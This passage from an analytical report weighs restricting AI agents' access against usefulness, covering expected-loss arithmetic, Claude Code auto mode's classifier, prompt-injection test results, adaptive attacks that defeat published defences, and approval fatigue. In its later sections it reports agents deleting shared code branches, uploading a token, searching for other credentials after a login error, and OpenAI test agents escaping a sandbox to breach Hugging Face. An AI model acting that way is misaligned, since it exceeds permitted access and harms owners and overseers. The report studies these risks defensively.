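| $300,000 | 0.1% | $300 | $3,000 | $15,000 |

Nobody has good figures for *p*. Researchers have shown many times that such thefts are possible, but not how often criminals attempt them or succeed. In September 2025 Willison told The Economist that attackers had not yet stolen millions of dollars this way. That is some evidence for a low rate, though people use agents much more now, and victims may not know how their data got out.

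For some users the uncertainty does not matter. If *p* lies anywhere between 0.1% and 5%, someone with $3,000 at stake should decline the restriction, while someone with $300,000 at stake at least breaks even. With $30,000 at stake, the decision depends on how seriously the user takes the higher figure. Someone who gives an 80% probability to *p* being 0.1% and a 20% probability to its being 5% has an average estimate of

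0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.08%.

Restriction is then worthwhile by a small margin, even though the user thinks the danger is probably negligible. If the higher figure has a 10% probability, the average falls to 0.59% and restriction is no longer worthwhile.

The calculation treats a failed task as worth nothing, but fixing a failure can also cost money. If each of the 150 extra failures cost the user $10 to fix, the yearly cost would rise to $1,800 and the break-even chance to 6%. However, a person who couldn't afford to lose $30,000 might reasonably pay more than the expected saving, as people do when they buy insurance. A developer can lower the cost by applying strict limits only to tasks that work just as well under them, but the exempted tasks keep their risk and, based on Ma and colleagues' results, may carry most of it.

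### Other people's messages

The calculation so far includes only the user's losses. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) points out that when a user asks an agent with broad privileges to answer one email, the agent may also be able to read the rest of the mailbox, the contacts, past conversations with the same sender and related calendar entries. Even without the message text, a record of who wrote to whom and when can reveal personal relationships and periods of absence.

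Many of those details concern people who wrote to the user in confidence, perhaps years before the assistant existed. They had no say in connecting the assistant and usually can't find out that it is there. If restriction makes the assistant slower or less capable, this mostly affects the user, who chooses the settings and so has a reason to underestimate the value of restriction.

Suppose instead that a theft would cost the user $30,000 and the user's correspondents $60,000 in total, and that the chance of theft is 0.5% a year. The user's own expected loss is $150, so paying $300 to avoid it does not seem worthwhile. But the expected loss to everyone is $450, so restriction is worth its cost overall. Counting everyone's losses lowers the break-even chance from 1% to 0.33%. Some harms to correspondents, such as a leaked diagnosis or private quarrel, are hard to price.

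Employers face the same problem with their staff. Sims reports in *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) can manage your entire digital life* that the security company Token found the agent OpenClaw in use at a fifth of its clients, possibly without approval from their IT departments. An employee who installs it saves time, but the company and its customers share the risk.

### Why people choose capability

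OpenClaw is a free personal agent that runs on the user's computer and can connect to email, files and payment services. The developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025. By 30 January 2026 it had more than 100,000 stars (public bookmarks) on GitHub, most of them gained within days (Padmanabhan, 2026, *Your assistant, your machine, your risk*). *Agents Unleashed* puts the number of installations in the millions, and *Your Agent, Their Asset* calls it the most widely deployed personal agent of early 2026. Stars and installations don't show how many people kept using it, but they show strong demand for an agent with broad access.

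People had good reasons to use OpenClaw. It could book flights, sort an inbox, do research and remember what it had learned between sessions. Users could message it through WhatsApp or Telegram, and it could notify them when something important arrived. They could also run it on hardware they controlled, with a model of their choice, rather than rely on a company's service. An assistant that could see only one folder would have offered much less of this.

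OpenClaw's makers acknowledged the danger. Steinberger warned users in the documentation, which describes a case where someone asked the agent to list the files in their home directory and it posted the whole list in a group chat. Jamieson O'Reilly, the project's security adviser, told Infosecurity's podcast that he would "by no means" give such an agent unfettered access to his business. Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw* reports that Chinese government agencies warned staff against installing it on office devices, while thousands of people attended a training session on it organised by a research centre under Shenzhen's health commission.

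Some people who know the risks still run agents with few restrictions because they find them more useful that way. Willison, who has done much to publicise the lethal trifecta, said in a 2025 talk that he gets "enormous value" from running programming agents with as few restrictions as possible, and that the risks deeply concern him.

Vendors respond to the same demand. The Economist observed in September 2025 that the industry kept releasing tools with the trifecta built in. Google offered Antigravity, its programming agent, while still working on a fix for data theft through prompt injection, which it listed as a known issue. Businesses may soon face similar choices. Security experts interviewed by Goldman (2026) for Fortune saw OpenClaw as a preview of systems that companies will feel pressure to deploy.

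Some people who choose a capable agent still limit what it can reach. Some hobbyists bought a separate computer to keep OpenClaw away from their main one. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) collected accounts in which users described the risk as the access they had granted at installation, and the runs that went well took place inside limits they had set beforehand. One person ran the agent on a rented server so that it couldn't reach their files. Another planned to use only a local model for internal material. That keeps the material from the company behind a commercial model, but a local model can also follow a planted instruction.

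## Whether robust models or human approval can replace restriction

Developers accept the drawbacks of restricting an agent mainly because its model may obey instructions in text written by a stranger. If models stopped doing that, most users would have little reason to confine a mail assistant to one folder. Meta intends its Rule of Two to apply only until then. In August 2026, staff at Anthropic suggested that Claude Code had nearly reached that point. One of them wrote that the company should have titled its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta".

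### The case for broad access

A robust model would rarely follow a planted instruction. If a second model also checked each action before the agent took it, an attacker would have to defeat both. The agent could then read whatever it needed for its task, including records that nobody could have listed in advance.

Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine at the company, which says its developers are more productive as a result. It also argues that organizations give up more by refusing to use agents as the agents take on work that once required a whole team.

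The earlier example of a $30,000 theft supports this argument. Restriction was worthwhile there only if it cut the yearly chance of theft by more than 1 percentage point. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. If an assistant faced five such attacks a year, the chance of a theft would be about 0.5%, and its user would be better off with broad access.

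Claude Code's auto mode uses this approach, with two checks described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A probe scans web pages, files and other tool results for attempts to hijack the agent, and adds a warning to the context window if it finds one. A classifier, itself a language model, then judges each potentially risky action before the agent carries it out. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, and reasons at length only about the actions it flagged.

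The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the material the agent has read or the agent's explanations. Text on an attacker's web page therefore can't influence the classifier directly, and neither can the agent's arguments for a command. If instructions on a page lead the agent to try to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier only has to recognise that the user never asked for this. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

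Auto mode does little to limit reading. It lets the agent open files without consulting the classifier, because reading a file changes nothing. The user's protection therefore depends on the model resisting an attack or the classifier catching the harmful action that follows.

### Anthropic's test of prompt injection

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced that most Claude apps would follow. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence behind the change, which comes from tests Anthropic ran or commissioned on its own product.

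For prompt injection, it commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, which used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Outside a test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft or fraud. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario 10 times, making 720 attempts, and compared Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex:

| Models | Check on actions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
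| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models | None | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | None | 19.03% |

The comparison with Codex may already be out of date, because OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published. Trajectory Labs also used its own software to connect both products to a browser, so the test left out the protections in each company's browser extension.

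Anthropic's models resisted almost every attack even without auto mode. If the 0.09% is an average over three models with 720 attempts each, two of 2,160 attempts succeeded. That left auto mode little room to improve the result, so the test is weak evidence of how much auto mode adds. It is still good evidence that the models resist these particular attacks.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find failures, so 7% is not the rate to expect in ordinary use.

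### What zero successes can show

A result of zero in 720 attempts is compatible with a true success rate somewhat above zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 720 independent attempts, the bound is 3 / 720, or about 0.4%.

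However, the 10 runs of each scenario repeated the same attack, and a model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again. If all 10 runs always had the same result, the effective sample would be the 72 scenarios, and the bound would rise to 3 / 72, or about 4%. The right bound is probably between 0.4% and 4%. Because no attack succeeded, nobody can tell how closely the runs of a scenario agree. In a campaign against 10,000 users, a rate of 0.4% would mean about 40 victims, and a rate of 4% would mean about 400.

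Neither bound covers an attack that someone designs after studying the defence. The test attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not in the results, and nobody revised them after seeing them fail against Opus 5 or auto mode. A real attacker can buy a subscription, experiment in private and use only the attacks that work. The rule of three is valid only if future attacks come from the same population as the tested ones, and an attacker has good reason to use different ones.

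According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Johann Rehberger later ran three variants of an attack five times each against Opus 5 in auto mode and reported success rates of 60% to 80%. Anthropic told him the behaviour was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company called auto mode a convenience feature with a "best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". Fifteen runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the zero success rate did not hold for an attack made for this target.

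### Attackers who revise their attempts

Earlier defences had shown the same gap between fixed and tailored attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence. In some tests, a language model proposed attacks, received a score for each and kept improving them. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time against the adapted attacks.

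Four of the defences against prompt injection show how varied the failures were:

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Adds markers to help the model distinguish trusted text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and flags any action that recurs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

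The fixed attacks in AgentDojo had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and 2% against Meta SecAlign. Human attackers did even better than the automated search. In an online contest held for the study, more than 500 participants between them succeeded in every scenario they tried, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of a subset of those scenarios.

These results cover those 12 systems and the models of the time, but not auto mode. The researchers also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and in some tests the attacker could see a detector's confidence score, which a commercial product might hide. So the paper gives no reason to expect auto mode to fail 90% of the time, but it does give a strong reason to discount any near-zero result from fixed attacks. Trajectory Labs' attacks were fixed by the time they were used on the models in the results.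 Anthropic must know this objection, since Carlini contributed to its article on auto mode.

Models have improved since then. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for a version of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. In coding tasks, attackers succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with 10 and 63.0% with 100. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic reports 0.1% with one attempt and 5% to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts. The gap is large, although the tests differed and so cannot show the exact improvement. Repeated attempts still raised the attacker's chance against Opus 4.7 at least fiftyfold, and a 5% chance is well above the break-even point in the example of the $30,000 theft.

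*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) repeated the exercise with newer frontier models, using a group of agents that exchanged notes as they searched for successful injections. The models still followed injected instructions. The instructions were deliberately harmless, because a model that would otherwise obey an injected instruction may refuse a harmful one when it recognises the harm.

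A model that refuses harmful instructions can still harm the user, because whether an action is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. Forwarding an invoice, for example, is routine if the address belongs to the accountant. Agent data injection exploits this by making a stranger's address look like the accountant's.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested jailbreaking, so its evidence is only indirect. The strongest automated attack succeeded on 5.0% to 8.8% of harmful requests, depending on the model, usually within the first one or two revisions. Developers of new defences have also become more careful in their claims. *SecOPD* (2026), which proposes a way to train models against adaptive injections, warns that "no defense should be treated as complete protection".

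### What human approval adds

Anthropic also compared auto mode with the human approval it replaces. For a coding study, the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

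Combining auto mode with the testers' review would have helped very little compared with auto mode alone. The testers refused only six dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, while auto mode blocked 800 that the testers approved. Together they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands and missed 110, or about 10%.

The testers were working on projects that weren't their own, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose files were at risk. But the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a real attacker would try to make them look ordinary. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it still missed 11% of the commands. He wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. Meanwhile, he is looking for productive ways to run agents without access to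 data or tools that could cause harm.

People become less careful as they see more permission prompts, an effect known as approval fatigue. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the high approval rate alone does not prove that people are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval. Many of those rejections may have nothing to do with safety, but people seem to give more thought to an occasional question about the whole task.

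Even an attentive person can judge only what appears on the screen. Suppose the mail assistant displays the question "Send the itinerary to your travel agent?" If the model wrote that question, an attacker who controls the model can make it describe any file as the itinerary and any address as the travel agent's, so the user may be approving a false description.

If ordinary software puts the real file and recipient in the approval prompt, as in the example of Bob's document, the user can spot a wrong one. But the prompt won't show what else the agent has read or why it chose that file. It also won't show whether the account number on a bill belongs to the airline, which the user would have to check elsewhere. If the assistant only reports a false departure time, the user has no action to approve.

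Auto mode's classifier also evaluates the command without using the agent's account of it, which leaves it short of information in a different way. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent names a particular job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that job or invented it.

The user knows what they meant, but the classifier has to infer it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in an earlier test, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For instance, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Review is more likely to work if the agent asks rarely, shows the exact action and asks someone who knows what the task requires.

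### Harm without an attacker

An agent that never obeyed a planted instruction could still do damage. Anthropic's internal log records an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches of code from a shared server. Another agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter the structure of a production database. Each agent was trying to help but went further than the user intended.

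Auto mode also checks for this kind of overreach. In the earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real examples (95% confidence interval roughly 9% to 30%). *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, used 128 prompts that deliberately left the scope or risk of a task unclear. It found a significantly higher miss rate, particularly because auto mode does not check some file edits. Anthropic skips the check for edits inside the project folder because programmers can review them afterwards.

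Evidence from real use is more favourable to auto mode. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap. The harm grades also came from a model.

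Restriction reduces the damage whatever its cause. Let *p*₁ be the yearly chance of a serious loss from prompt injection, *p*₂ the chance of one from the agent's own mistakes, and *L* the size of the loss. If these are the only causes and both lead to the same loss, the expected yearly loss is approximately

(*p*₁ + *p*₂) · *L*.

A more robust model lowers *p*₁, while giving the agent less data lowers *L*, which affects both terms. Suppose *p*₁ is 1%, *p*₂ is 2% and *L* is $30,000, so the expected loss is $900 a year. A model immune to injection would save $300. Limiting the agent to a tenth of the data would save $810 if the loss shrank in proportion, though the user would have to weigh that saving against the tasks the agent could no longer do.

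In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. They used software flaws and publicly exposed credentials they had found belonging to Hugging Face users. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. The harm from an agent finding a credential depends on what the credential unlocks, whatever the agent's reason for taking it.

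### Restrictions fail too

OpenAI had not meant those agents to reach the internet. They worked in a sandbox and could get software packages only through an internal store called Artifactory. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of the store. It took the store offline, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The next day, agents began getting out through a different, previously unknown flaw.

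Restrictions also fail through simple mistakes. According to Sophos, the prompt in Anthropic's security tests told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude attacked real systems that it took to be part of the exercise. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that could let code from a downloaded project run before the user agreed to trust the project.

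Users also remove restrictions. By June 2026, nearly half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. The best practical argument for auto mode is probably that a looser check people leave on may protect them better than a strict one they disable.

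A restriction can lead to the behaviour it is meant to prevent. In May 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run was given a spreadsheet task with links it could not open, and it tried to break into Artifactory to reach them. An agent in Anthropic's log met a login error and began searching the computer for other tokens. So a developer who withholds access also needs to train the agent to accept that it can't always finish a task.

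These failures do not all count equally against restriction. OpenAI had reduced its model's usual refusals for tests that rewarded breaking into systems, and those conditions are quite unlike a mail assistant looking up a flight. At Anthropic, the standard isolation software worked and the failures came from the company's own additions, which is a reason to build restrictions from well-tested parts. The simplest restrictions also have fewer ways to fail. If the user has never connected a mailbox, a bug in the sandbox does not by itself expose any mail.

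Stricter limits burden developers as well as users. OpenAI (2026) said that its tighter controls after the Hugging Face incident would slow its research.

A developer can use a robust model and restrictions together. If the model obeys one attack in 100 and the restriction fails one time in 50, an attack gets past both only once in 5,000, provided the two failures are independent. They may not be, because an agent that has accepted an attacker's goal may search for a flaw in its sandbox.
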